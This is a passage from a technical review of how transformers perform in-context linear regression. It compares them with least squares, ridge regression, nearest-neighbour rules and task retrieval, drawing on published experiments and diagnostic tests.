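| Examples | Least squares | Ridge regression, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
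| 10 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 0.053 | 0.046 |

The error of least squares rises from 15 examples to 18, then falls after the number of examples passes the dimension, a pattern called double descent. Ridge regression avoids the peak because its penalty keeps the weights from growing when the inputs barely vary in some direction.

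These figures measure error against the noise-free output. Scoring against noisy labels instead would raise every entry by σ²/d, which is 0.05 here. At 19, 20 and 21 examples, the expected error of least squares is infinite, so any measured average depends on the few worst prompts in the test set and can change a lot between test sets. The median error is steadier, and a chart that also shows it is less misleading.

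Garg and colleagues trained their transformer on exact labels and tested it on labels with noise of variance 1. Its error rose and fell as that of least squares did, and the two were close except near 20 examples. Ridge regression would have done better on these prompts, but learning a penalty would not have reduced the model's error on the exact labels used in training.

The peak in error is better evidence that the model behaves like least squares than its low error on clean prompts. Any good method has a low error when the labels are exact, but few methods get worse as the prompt grows from 15 to 18 examples. Averaging and neighbour rules improve steadily. Gradient descent from zero weights also produces the peak if it runs long enough, so this test can't distinguish it from least squares.

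Long noisy prompts are a fairly easy test for a transformer because the noise adds much more error than small inaccuracies in the model do. At 40 examples, noise alone gives least squares an error of 0.053, almost a hundred times the transformer's error on clean prompts. In the same experiment, a transformer with only 1.2 million parameters came close to least squares at that length, and larger models did little better.

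### Training on noisy labels

Akyürek and colleagues put noise in the training prompts instead. They trained models at several values of σ²/τ², the Bayes-optimal ridge penalty, and compared the models' predictions with those of least squares and of ridge regression at four penalties. The table shows the squared prediction differences, multiplied by 100,000.

| Compared with | No noise | σ²/τ² = 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
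|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.3 | 13 | 40 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11 | 3.3 | 11 | 82 | 292 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 35 | 9.7 | 3.9 | 45 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86 | 44 | 3.3 | 68 |
| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75 | 6.1 |

The Bayes-optimal penalty has the smallest number in every column. With the most noise, the transformer is 68 times further from least squares than from the correct ridge regression. The evidence is weaker at a ratio of 1/16 because the next penalty on the list is only three times further away.

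These differences are all small in absolute terms. The largest is about 0.005, which would probably not be visible in an error curve averaged over about a thousand prompts. A researcher who looked only at error curves could conclude that the transformer was doing least squares in all five cases.

The two experiments are consistent. Each model came close to the best predictor for its own training prompts, and when Garg and colleagues changed the noise in testing, their model kept predicting in much the same way. A paper that reports a match with "linear regression" should therefore give the noise level in both training and testing, because otherwise the reader can't tell which penalty the model should have learned.

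A single ridge penalty is right only if every prompt has the same noise level. When the level varies between prompts and the model isn't told what it is, the best predictor has to estimate it from the examples. If the labels lie close to some linear function, the noise is probably low and the penalty should be small. *Linear transformers are versatile in-context learners* (2024) trained simplified transformers, whose attention leaves out the exponential weighting, on prompts with varying noise. The models adapted to the noise in each prompt and did better than baselines built from the ridge formula. Ridge regression with a fixed penalty is no longer optimal in this setting, so a model can beat it without beating the optimal predictor.

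### How close is close enough

A gap between a model and an estimator matters if another method would explain it. When Akyürek and colleagues trained without noise, their model differed from least squares by about 0.00001. The first column of their results suggests that the gap between ridge regression and least squares grows roughly with the square of the penalty. By that rule, a penalty of about 0.02 would also produce a gap of 0.00001. The comparison with least squares easily rules out a penalty of 1/4, but it can't distinguish no penalty from a very small one.

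An error of 0.0006 is low enough to rule out a nearest-neighbour rule, but it does not show that the model carries out least squares as a computer program would. Only rounding would limit the program's error. In 32-bit arithmetic, the usual choice for neural networks, each rounding changes a number by up to about 6 parts in 100 million, so squared errors can fall to around 10⁻¹⁴.

On a chart 10 centimetres high with a linear axis from 0 to 1, an error of 0.0006 sits 0.06 millimetres above zero, so the transformer's curve and the least-squares curve look like one line. A logarithmic axis separates them because every tenfold reduction takes up the same height, and going from 0.0006 to 10⁻¹⁴ takes almost eleven such reductions. A linear axis is still better for short prompts, where the errors lie between 0 and 1 and the shape of the decline matters, so both charts are useful.

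In a 2024 workshop paper, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues measured how low the error gets on noiseless problems with enough examples to determine the weights exactly. The transformers' mean squared error levelled off at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent. Each step of gradient descent removes a share of the remaining error, so it keeps improving until rounding stops it.

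To find the cause, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on basic operations from linear algebra. The models had trouble learning to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry with high precision. This is a serious limitation because both gradient descent and the ridge formula consist largely of multiplications.

The gap narrowed in the follow-up, *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025), but remained large. The paper used problems with 20 examples in 5 dimensions and transformers of up to 64 layers. The deepest reached an error of about 10⁻⁸, a thousand times lower than the earlier 10⁻⁵, though gradient descent was still almost a million times more precise. Adding layers helped less and less. The transformers' error floor therefore depends on the size of the model and the problem, and is not fixed at 10⁻⁵.

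Liu and colleagues traced the floor to two causes and changed the training to address both. The first is softmax attention, the standard kind, which turns similarity scores into positive weights that sum to one and so can only approximate a product. They replaced it with two kinds of layer that multiply numbers directly. Linear attention leaves out the softmax step, and BaseConv transforms its input in two different ways and multiplies the results entry by entry.

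The second cause is noise in the training itself. Each update uses a small random batch of problems, and once the error is tiny, the differences between batches outweigh the signal that would reduce it further. Liu and colleagues therefore adjust the learning rate according to how closely the gradients agree in direction.

The researchers also trained models on an easier target, which was to carry out one step of gradient descent rather than go from the examples straight to the answer. In testing, they applied the learned step repeatedly. The error on a single step fell to about 10⁻¹³, and repeated steps solved the whole problem to between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹³, close to the precision of gradient descent itself.

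This shows that a network can represent a precise algorithm and learn it when training specifies the steps. It is much weaker evidence about which algorithm a transformer finds when it is given only examples and answers. When Liu and colleagues replaced attention with BaseConv and trained on the whole problem at once, the model did not reach high precision.

The training loss in the original experiment rewards precision even less. It averages the error over prompts with 0 to 40 examples, and even the best predictor makes large errors on the shorter ones. By the formula for least squares, the lowest possible average is about 0.26 on the normalised scale. Reducing the error at 40 examples from 0.0006 to zero would lower the average by about 0.000015, which is hard to detect from batches of 64 random prompts.

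## Prompts on which a neighbour rule and linear regression disagree

A neighbour rule is the natural first hypothesis for how a transformer predicts, because a single attention layer that reads labels computes a soft version of one. Least squares also predicts with a weighted sum of the labels, but its weights can be negative, so an experimenter can choose queries on which the two methods give very different answers.

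### Attention as a weighted average of labels

Suppose an attention layer scores each example by the inner product of its input xᵢ with the query x, and reads out the labels. Its prediction is

Σ exp(β xᵢ·x) yᵢ / Σ exp(β xᵢ·x),

where the number β controls how strongly the layer favours high scores. This has the form of the Nadaraya–Watson kernel smoother, a statistical method from 1964:

Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ).

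The kernel K sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the method an early precursor of attention.

To see how inner products turn into distances, expand ‖xᵢ − x‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖x‖² − 2xᵢ·x. This gives

exp(β xᵢ·x) = exp(−β‖xᵢ − x‖²/2) · exp(β‖xᵢ‖²/2) · exp(β‖x‖²/2).

The last factor is the same for every example, so it cancels. If all the inputs have the same length, the middle factor cancels too, and the layer is exactly a smoother with a Gaussian kernel, as *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows for inputs of length 1. If the lengths differ, the middle factor remains and gives longer inputs more weight. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) includes this factor in its general formula. With 20 Gaussian coordinates and β = 1/√20, this factor alone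 gives an input whose squared length is one standard deviation above average about twice the weight of an input at the average.

Training sets β, which determines how local the average is. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024) shows that training one attention unit of this kind amounts to choosing the kernel's width. For example, if every training function is constant, the best choice is to weight all the labels equally.

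### A layer that learns to copy the nearest label

*One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can train one attention layer to implement the one-nearest-neighbour rule. The inputs are random points on a sphere, and the labels can be random signs, +1 or −1. The training target for each query is the label of the nearest example, which on a sphere is the one with the largest inner product with the query. The layer weights each example in proportion to the exponential of β times that inner product. If two examples have inner products of 0.9 and 0.8, the first gets 2.7 times the weight of the second when β = 10, and about 22,000 times when β = 100. Training drives β towards infinity, and the training error goes to zero.

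The proof assumes that all the attention weights start at zero except one, which stops the layer from attending to the query's own empty label. In simulations with random starting weights, 16 to 64 examples and 8 or 16 dimensions, the layer still learned the rule. It also keeps following the rule on other data from the sphere, provided that no example with a different label is almost as close to the query as the nearest example.

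Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, proved that a one-layer transformer can't always compute the majority label of three nearest neighbours in a single pass. For example, if the scores are evenly spaced, the attention weights are proportional to 1, r, r², r³ and so on. Suppose the second and third neighbours have one label and all the other examples have the opposite one. The second and third should win the vote, but they can't outweigh the first and fourth, because 1 + r³ − r − r² equals (1 − r)²(1 + r), which is never negative. Wu and Cao's layer succeeds when it can work in steps, selecting and then masking one neighbour at a time.

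These theorems cover what one layer can learn when a neighbour rule is the right answer, so they don't establish what a 12-layer model learns from linear functions.

### Regression weights can be negative

Substituting the least-squares formula into the prediction ŵ·x gives

ŵ·x = Σ aᵢyᵢ, with a = X(XᵀX)⁻¹x.

Ridge regression inverts the matrix XᵀX + λI. In both cases the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs.

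Suppose the earlier examples are (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, and the query is (−1, 2). The query equals −3 times the first input plus 2 times the second. A linear function that fits both examples must combine their labels in the same way, so its value at the query is −3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 0. The table compares the weights of several methods.

| Predictor | Weight on label 2 | Weight on label 3 | Prediction |
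|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| One gradient step, η = 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attention average, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 2.88 |
| One neighbour | 0 | 1 | 3 |

If a rule averages the labels using non-negative weights that add up to one, its prediction lies between the smallest and largest labels. This holds for any measure of distance, including one that a network has learned. A prediction of 0 is outside that range, so no such rule can produce it.

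*Nonparametric estimation of the conditional distribution at regression boundary points* (2017) shows the same thing with a line through two points. Extending the line past the second point gives the first label a negative weight. If that weight is set to zero and the other is rescaled to one, the prediction is the second label.

The least-squares weights also depend on all the inputs jointly. If the second input were (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the query would be −1 times the first input plus 2 times the second. The weight on the first label would change from −3 to −1, even though the first example and the query stayed the same. In an attention average, changing one example multiplies the weights of all the others by the same factor.

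Linear regression and neighbour rules can both be described as weighting labels by similarity. *Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) rewrites least squares as attention without the softmax. After a change of coordinates that removes the correlations between the inputs, each label's weight is the inner product of its input with the query. An example whose input points the opposite way from the query gets a negative weight, which no neighbour rule allows. Evidence that a model weights labels by similarity therefore fits both accounts, and the sign of the weights is more informative.

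Transformers can give examples negative weights even with softmax attention. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* trained one-layer models on noisy linear functions in 5 dimensions, with 40 examples per prompt. With a single attention head (one set of attention weights), the model learned a kernel smoother whose output it multiplied by about 1.4. With two heads, it learned a better predictor. One head, with β of about 0.13, gives more weight to examples that point the same way as the query, and the other, with β of about −0.13, gives more weight to those that point the opposite way. The model subtracts the second head's average from the first's and multiplies the result by about 3.5.

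When β is this small, the difference is nearly linear in the inner products. The result is close to one gradient step of size 2 × 0.13 × 3.5, or about 0.91. The formula for the best step size gives 0.86 for this problem. So two averages together can make predictions that a single average can't, and we can't tell which kind of rule a model has learned from the fact that it uses softmax attention.

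### Changing how the query relates to the examples

Predictions outside the range of the labels are fairly rare on ordinary prompts. The query's true output comes from the same distribution as the k labels, so it falls outside their range with probability 2/(k + 1), or about 5% with 40 examples. These prompts are worth checking separately, but an experimenter can also construct queries on which the methods disagree more often.

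Garg and colleagues tested their trained transformer on several such queries. The table shows its normalised errors. The figures for the one-neighbour rule are rough calculations, except for the zeros, which are exact.

| Query | Examples | One neighbour | Least squares | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary | 40 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| Examples in one orthant, query elsewhere | 20 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.062 |
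| Examples in one orthant, query elsewhere | 40 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Equal to an example | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Equal to an example | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Orthogonal to all examples | 19 | 1.5 | 1 | about 1 |

**Examples in one orthant.** An orthant is a region in which every coordinate keeps a fixed sign, like a quadrant in two dimensions. Garg and colleagues chose random signs for each prompt and applied them to every example input, but drew the query as usual. In 20 dimensions, the query falls in the same orthant as the examples about once in a million prompts.

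On these prompts the examples bunch together, but their average squared distance from the query is 40, the same as on ordinary prompts. Because of the bunching, their labels share an offset unrelated to the query's output. Averaging more neighbours doesn't remove the offset, and averaging all the labels gives an error of about 1.6. The transformer's error is 0.004, which rules out all of these neighbour rules. This error also rules out averaging the vectors yᵢxᵢ with step size 1, which has an error above 7 because the bunching makes it badly overestimate the weights along the examples' common direction.

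Under this mismatch, the model's error is three times its usual level at 20 examples and almost seven times at 40, although Garg and colleagues say that the mismatch does not affect the model. Some increase is expected because inputs from one orthant vary little except along their common direction, which makes the other parts of the weight vector harder to recover. If the model's inaccuracy acts like slight noise in the labels, this difficulty should multiply its error by roughly 2.6, which would explain most of the increase at 20 examples and less of it at 40.

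**A query equal to an example.** As in the first worked example, this test can't distinguish least squares from copying the nearest label. It rules out the three-neighbour rule, which mixes in two irrelevant labels, and a single tuned gradient step, which has an error of roughly 0.2 at 10 examples. The model's error at 10 examples is 0.001, which also shows that it fits the examples it has seen. With the same number of examples, even the best predictor has an error of 0.5 on an ordinary query.

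**A query orthogonal to every example.** The examples carry no information about the answer, so the best prediction is zero and the best error is 1. A neighbour rule instead copies the label of the example with the shortest input, which is the nearest when all the examples are at right angles to the query. The model's error near 1 is evidence against a neighbour rule, but it doesn't distinguish between least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero weights and a model that always answers zero, because all of these predict exactly zero. Even Garg and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.2 million parameters, reached the best possible error.

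For this test, predictions are more useful to record than errors. The true output is independent of the prompt and averages to zero, so the expected error is 1 plus the mean squared prediction. Predicting the average of all 19 labels would raise the expected error only to 1.05, and with 1,280 prompts, chance can shift the measured error by 0.05. The difference would be easy to see in the mean squared prediction.

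### Moving the query and measuring the slope

When the examples stay fixed and the query moves along a line through the origin, a linear function's prediction follows a straight line, while the one-neighbour rule's prediction changes in steps. Far from the origin, the nearest example is the one whose input extends furthest in the direction of travel, so the one-neighbour prediction stops changing. An attention average changes more smoothly but levels off at the same label.

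Garg and colleagues' model followed linear regression's straight line. Its error rose little when they doubled the query's length or shrank it to a sixteenth, and grew slowly beyond that range. The linear response within the range is good evidence against neighbour rules, and a few prompts are enough to show it.

A flat stretch further out is weaker evidence for a neighbour rule. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained transformers on functions ax + b of a single number. When they drew a, b and x uniformly between −5 and 5, every training output lay between −30 and 30. On the function 9x, the largest model's predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then went flat. They conclude that their models do not perform linear regression.

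The models don't seem to average neighbours either. A neighbour rule levels off at a label from the prompt, while these models levelled off near the limit of their training outputs. Naim and colleagues also compared their models with a three-neighbour rule, which is a strong baseline in one dimension because 40 examples cover the line densely. On functions like those in training, a 12-layer model had a squared error that rounded to 0.0, against 0.03 for the neighbour rule. When they drew a and b with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the functions were steeper and the model's error was 73.5, against 4.0 for the neighbour rule. A model that averaged three neighbours would have had a much smaller error on these functions.

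In Garg and colleagues' gradient test, the model's gradient pointed almost exactly in the ideal direction. This also rules out the one-neighbour rule, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere because a small movement of the query usually doesn't change which example is nearest.

An attention average, however, has a slope that can point in nearly the right direction. Its gradient is β times the covariance between the inputs and the labels, computed with the attention weights. If those weights are nearly equal, the gradient points in nearly the same direction as a single gradient-descent step from zero. With either 10 or 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the cosine between that step's direction and the ideal one is about 0.8, where 1 means perfect alignment and two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.2 in absolute value. A reported alignment of 0.8 would therefore be weak evidence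 about the method, but the value close to 1 reported by Garg and colleagues rules out a broad attention average.

### Using the negative of an example's input

Another simple test is to take one example, xᵢ → yᵢ, and use −xᵢ as the query. This test is derived here from the algebra, not taken from a reported experiment. Every linear function that fits the example and has no constant term gives −yᵢ at −xᵢ. With exact labels, least squares predicts −yᵢ for any number of examples.

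In the two-dimensional example, the query (−1, 0) is the negative of the first input. Least squares predicts −2, ridge regression with λ = 1 predicts −1.4, and one gradient step of size 1 predicts −2.5. The one-neighbour rule predicts 2, and every other averaging rule predicts a value between 2 and 3.

In 20 dimensions, the squared distance from −xᵢ to xᵢ is about 80, twice the usual squared distance between two inputs, so a neighbour rule almost never uses the one example that determines the answer. Relative to the remaining examples, −xᵢ is an ordinary random query, so the one-neighbour rule has its usual error of about 1 with 40 examples. The query also has the same distribution as the training queries, so its length or direction can't explain a failure by the model, although a query exactly opposite an example would be new to the model.

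The test is most useful with short prompts. With 10 examples, least squares has an error of 0.5 on ordinary queries and 0 on this one, so a model that fits a linear function should also be much more accurate on this query.

A model could still pass by finding the example most nearly parallel to the query, copying its label and flipping the sign if the two point in opposite directions. The query (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which also has the same distribution as a training query, guards against this. The correct answer is (y₁ + y₂)/√2. Copying one label, with or without flipping its sign, generally gives a different answer, and averaging the two labels gives an answer 29% too small in magnitude.

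## Testing whether the model retrieves a task stored in training

A model would pass every test in the previous section if it had stored the weight vectors from its training and picked the one that best fits the examples. To detect this lookup, the experimenter has to change the tasks as well as the queries.

### How well a stored weight vector could do

Garg and colleagues calculated the lowest error a model could reach by retrieving a task vector stored in training. If the model always finds the stored vector w closest to the new task w\*, its normalised error is ‖w − w\*‖²/d. In simulations with d = 20, this error averaged 0.216 with 32 million stored vectors, the number used to train their model, and 0.505 with 10,000. Their model's actual error with 40 examples was 0.0006.

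We can check the two simulated figures against each other. By the volume argument used earlier for the neighbour rule, the squared distance to the closest of N stored vectors shrinks as N^(−2/d), which is N^(−0.1) here. Going from 10,000 vectors to 32 million multiplies N by 3,200, so the error should fall by a factor of 3,200^0.1, or about 2.24, to 0.225. This is within 5% of the simulated value. By the same rule, a model that picked from a list of stored vectors would need about 10³³ of them to reach an error of 0.0006.

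Garg and colleagues also trained models on limited lists of weight vectors, with fresh inputs for every prompt. With 1,000 vectors the model learned something useful about new tasks. With 10,000 its error came close to that of the unrestricted model, far below the 0.505 expected from using the best stored vector. In a separate experiment they limited the number of complete prompts, inputs included. Training on 100,000 prompts gave non-trivial accuracy, and a million came close to the unrestricted result. They left the curriculum out of that experiment because it zeroes some coordinates early in training, which would have created extra prompts.

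The bound applies only to a model that picks one stored vector. Any weight vector in 20 dimensions is a combination of 20 independent stored ones, so a model that can combine them could reach zero error. But it would have to find the right combination from the examples, which is the same regression problem in different coordinates.

A more serious gap is that error on new tasks can't rule out a model that retrieves a stored vector when one matches the examples and fits a line when none does. Training strongly rewards retrieval. With exact labels, different stored vectors give different outputs on the same input, so one example is in principle enough to identify a task from the list. A perfect retriever would therefore err only on the empty prompt, for an average training loss of about 1/41, or 0.024, compared with 0.26 for least squares.

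### The best predictor for a finite list of tasks

Raventós and colleagues closed this gap by comparing the model directly with the ideal retriever, which they call dMMSE, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. For stored vectors w₁, …, w_N it estimates

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − Xwᵢ‖² / (2σ²)).

Each pᵢ is the probability of stored task i given the prompt, if all N tasks were equally likely beforehand. Ridge regression with λ = σ² also averages tasks, weighted by their probability given the prompt, but it uses a Gaussian prior instead of a list of stored tasks.

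Suppose the list holds only (2, 3) and (1, −1), the noise variance is 0.25 and the query is (2, 1).

| Examples | Hidden task | Right answer | dMMSE | Ridge, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) → 2 | (2, 3), on the list | 7 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −2 | (2, −2), not on the list | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

In the top row, dMMSE assigns (2, 3) a probability of 0.88 after a single example, so it comes close to the answer even though the prompt contains no information about the second coordinate. In the bottom row, it settles on (1, −1), the less bad of its two options. With more examples, ridge regression would approach 2, while dMMSE would stay at 1.

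Because dMMSE is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the training data, a model with enough capacity and perfect training would make the same predictions. A model that predicts like ridge regression instead has a higher training loss than dMMSE.

### Measuring which one the model follows

Raventós and colleagues used 8 dimensions, prompts of 16 pairs and a noise variance of 0.25. They drew a fixed list of N weight vectors, each defining a task, and trained a transformer on prompts generated from that list. They then computed the squared difference between the model's predictions and those of each of the two predictors, both on tasks from the list, with new inputs and noise, and on new tasks drawn from the Gaussian.

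A model that retrieves stored tasks should match dMMSE on both listed and new tasks, including dMMSE's mistakes on the new ones. A model that does regression should match ridge on both. A model that switches between the two methods should match dMMSE on listed tasks and ridge on new ones. Garg's test would miss this last case.

Their base model had 8 layers. With up to about 64 training tasks, its error closely matched that of dMMSE, so it did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. Above 64, it began to do better than dMMSE on new tasks and worse on the training tasks.

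This gradual change could mean that the model hadn't yet seen each task often enough to memorise it. To test this, Raventós and colleagues kept the list of tasks fixed and trained on more prompts, raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then 1,024. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra training brought the model closer to dMMSE, as one would expect from more training on the same tasks. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, on both listed and new tasks. They call the point where the direction reverses the task-diversity threshold. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

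With 2¹⁵ tasks, even the smallest of these runs showed the model each task about 3,900 times. The two predictors also still differed at that number of tasks. The volume argument, with its constant worked out, reproduces Garg's two simulated values to within 3%. In 8 dimensions, it gives an error of about 0.12 for the closest of 32,768 stored vectors, which is about three times the error of ridge regression with 15 examples.

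Raventós and colleagues considered whether the model was still retrieving stored tasks, but imprecisely. They replaced each stored vector in dMMSE with a narrow Gaussian centred on it and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still beat this smoothed version.

They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. The model trained on 2⁵ tasks did as badly on these as dMMSE. With 2¹⁰ training tasks it did better than dMMSE but worse than ridge regression, and with 2¹⁵ it matched ridge regression.

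### The threshold depends on the model

The published switching points for 8-dimensional regression differ by a factor of about a hundred. The table also includes runs in higher dimensions and a simplified model, which is described below.

| Model | Dimension | Tasks at the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, 4 layers | 8 | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Raventós and colleagues, 8 layers | 8 | 16,384 to 32,768 |
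| Raventós and colleagues, 12 layers | 8, 16, 32 | roughly 16,000, 33,000, 66,000 |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2 layers | 8 | 128 to 362 |
| Linear attention, 1 layer | d | about d |

Definitions of the threshold vary too. Raventós and colleagues define it by which way the model moves with more data, while Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, define it by which predictor the model resembles at the end of training. Still, capacity matters, since making Raventós's small model deeper or wider raised its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the base model's threshold but made the model less accurate.

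The threshold roughly doubles when the dimension d doubles, whereas a list of tasks would have to grow exponentially with d to cover the space of possible tasks evenly. With 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks, the transformers stayed close to ridge regression at every dimension tested, while dMMSE moved further from it as d rose.

Garg's model did well on new tasks, even though 10,000 training tasks in 20 dimensions would probably fall below the threshold for a model of that size. This is possible because a model can be close to ridge regression with far fewer tasks than the threshold. Raventós's results suggest that much longer training on those 10,000 vectors could have made Garg's model worse on new tasks.

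The simplified model in the last row of the table, a single attention layer without softmax, can be solved exactly. Its prediction is essentially the averaging estimator multiplied by a learned matrix. *In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, by Lu, Letey and colleagues, uses random matrix theory to derive the model's error when the dimension d, the prompt length and the number of tasks N grow in proportion. For large N, the gap between its error on new tasks and on training tasks shrinks as d/N, whereas for dMMSE the gap shrinks only as (d/N)^(2/d). In 8 dimensions, doubling the number of tasks therefore halves the gap for linear attention but reduces it by only 16% for dMMSE.

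*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places the change in this model at N = d, and finds that it stays there even when the training tasks vary more in some directions than others. A rough explanation is that fewer than d tasks leave some directions empty, and the matrix can learn to discard them, which improves its predictions on the training tasks but worsens them on new ones. Once the tasks span the whole space, there are no empty directions to discard, and a single matrix can't store a long list of tasks. A deep transformer can store many more, which may be why it needs thousands of tasks rather than eight.

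### Ridge regression first, retrieval later

Below the threshold, whether a model retrieves a stored task can also depend on when in training we test it. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers in 8 dimensions with a noise variance of 0.125 and tracked their error on new tasks. With 16 to 128 training tasks, the error first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose to that of dMMSE. These models first learned a method that worked on any task, then replaced it with one that worked only on the training tasks. With 362 or more tasks, the error fell to that of ridge regression and stayed there. With 182 or 256, it ended between the two.

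*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar split in a simplified model, whose test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many.

It isn't surprising that a model ends up with the solution that has the lower training loss. The puzzle is why it would learn ridge regression first. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity, borrowed from Bayesian statistics. After n samples, the log-odds in favour of ridge regression are approximately

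(λ_dMMSE − λ_ridge) log n − (L_ridge − L_dMMSE) n,

where L is a solution's loss and λ, here unrelated to the ridge penalty, measures its complexity. The complexity term grows only logarithmically, so it can dominate early on, but the loss term always wins in the end. A longer list makes dMMSE more complex and its advantage in loss smaller, and both changes delay the switch.

To test this, they estimated λ from how much the loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. As the theory predicts, the estimate for retrieving models grew with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge phase appeared. But it unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks, which may mean that those models only partly reached dMMSE. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and nobody has shown that gradient-based training follows it.

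Wurgaft and colleagues turned a similar idea into numerical predictions. They treat the trained model's output as a weighted average of the dMMSE and ridge predictions. After t training steps, the log-odds of the weight on dMMSE are

γ t^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_dMMSE^β − K_ridge^β).

ΔL is dMMSE's advantage in training loss. K is a predictor's complexity, which they estimate by compressing its code and data, so a longer list makes dMMSE more complex. Only α, β and γ are fitted. Across their linear regression experiments, the formula explained on average 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions without using the network's weights. This strongly supports the weighted average as a description of behaviour, but gives weaker support to the explanation, since a flexible curve with a similar shape might fit as well. In line with the theory, wider networks retrieved more, and the fitted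 penalty on complexity fell as width increased.

### Does the threshold last?

Both theories imply that a model trained on any finite list of tasks should eventually come to rely on retrieval. According to Wurgaft and colleagues, the time this takes grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, so an apparent threshold could mean only that training ended before the switch. When they trained models to infer the mix of colours in an urn, they saw a slow drift towards retrieval even with many tasks. They present this as evidence against Raventós's finding that models above the threshold only move closer to the general solution.

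Raventós and colleagues had anticipated this objection and trained their small model for 2 million steps, or about a billion prompts, but the threshold didn't move. They also measured the step at which each model came closest to ridge regression. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, this step grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. Beyond that the trend broke, and the models were still approaching ridge regression when training ended. If the models were merely slow to switch to ridge regression, the earlier trend should have continued for longer.

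*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) could reconcile these findings. Its transformers learned Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. With more than about 256 training chains, a model memorised only some of them, and the share it memorised fell as the number of chains grew. Extrapolating the trend suggests that with more than about 5,000 chains it would memorise none, however long it trained. Limited capacity would then make the threshold permanent for a given network. But this is an extrapolation from a different task, and Carroll and colleagues leave the question open for linear regression.

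### Recovering the model's prior

All of these studies compare predictions, but different priors can lead to the same prediction. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives a two-dimensional example. After the single observation (1, 1) → 1, a Gaussian prior and a prior that puts some of its probability at zero can both give an average weight vector of (0.5, 0.5). Comparing average predictions can't tell these priors apart, even though the Gaussian prior leaves one cluster of plausible weight vectors and the other leaves two.

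Their method recovers the model's whole distribution over weight vectors by letting the model continue its own prompt. They supply a random input, sample a label from the model's output, add the pair to the prompt and repeat this 56 times. A least-squares fit to the completed sequence gives one weight vector, and repeating the whole procedure many times gives a sample from the distribution. Starting with an empty prompt gives a sample from the model's prior. The method needs a probability distribution over labels to sample from, so they trained the model to choose among 256 bins instead of predicting one number.

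With 8 training tasks in 8 dimensions, the recovered prior clustered around the 8 stored vectors. This is more direct evidence of retrieval than a match in predictions. The method also reproduced the shift towards ridge regression as the number of tasks grew, and the temporary ridge phase during training with 32 tasks.

However, the model trained on 8 tasks matched neither reference distribution on a prompt from a new task. It may do something on unfamiliar tasks that neither dMMSE nor ridge regression describes. Or the method may fail there, because it assumes that the order of the examples doesn't affect the model in the long run, which Aswadi and colleagues couldn't verify.

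### Running the test

The switch can come anywhere from about d training tasks to tens of thousands, so the sizes of the task lists should span that range. Aswadi and colleagues trained 17 models, doubling the list from 1 task to 65,536. Each model took about 90 minutes to train, or roughly 25 hours for the set on a single graphics card. A control model that gets a new task for every prompt shows how close this architecture can come to ridge regression at best. Carroll and colleagues made each longer list contain the shorter ones, which lets us compare all the models on a task they have all seen.

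Each model should be tested on tasks from its own training list, with fresh inputs and noise, and on new Gaussian tasks. Midpoints between listed tasks are also useful, but the average of two random vectors is about 30% shorter than either, which makes the labels smaller and the task easier. Raventós and colleagues therefore rescaled each midpoint to the average length of its two endpoints. Tasks from a region that the training distribution never covers don't test for retrieval, because a model could fail on them without retrieving anything.

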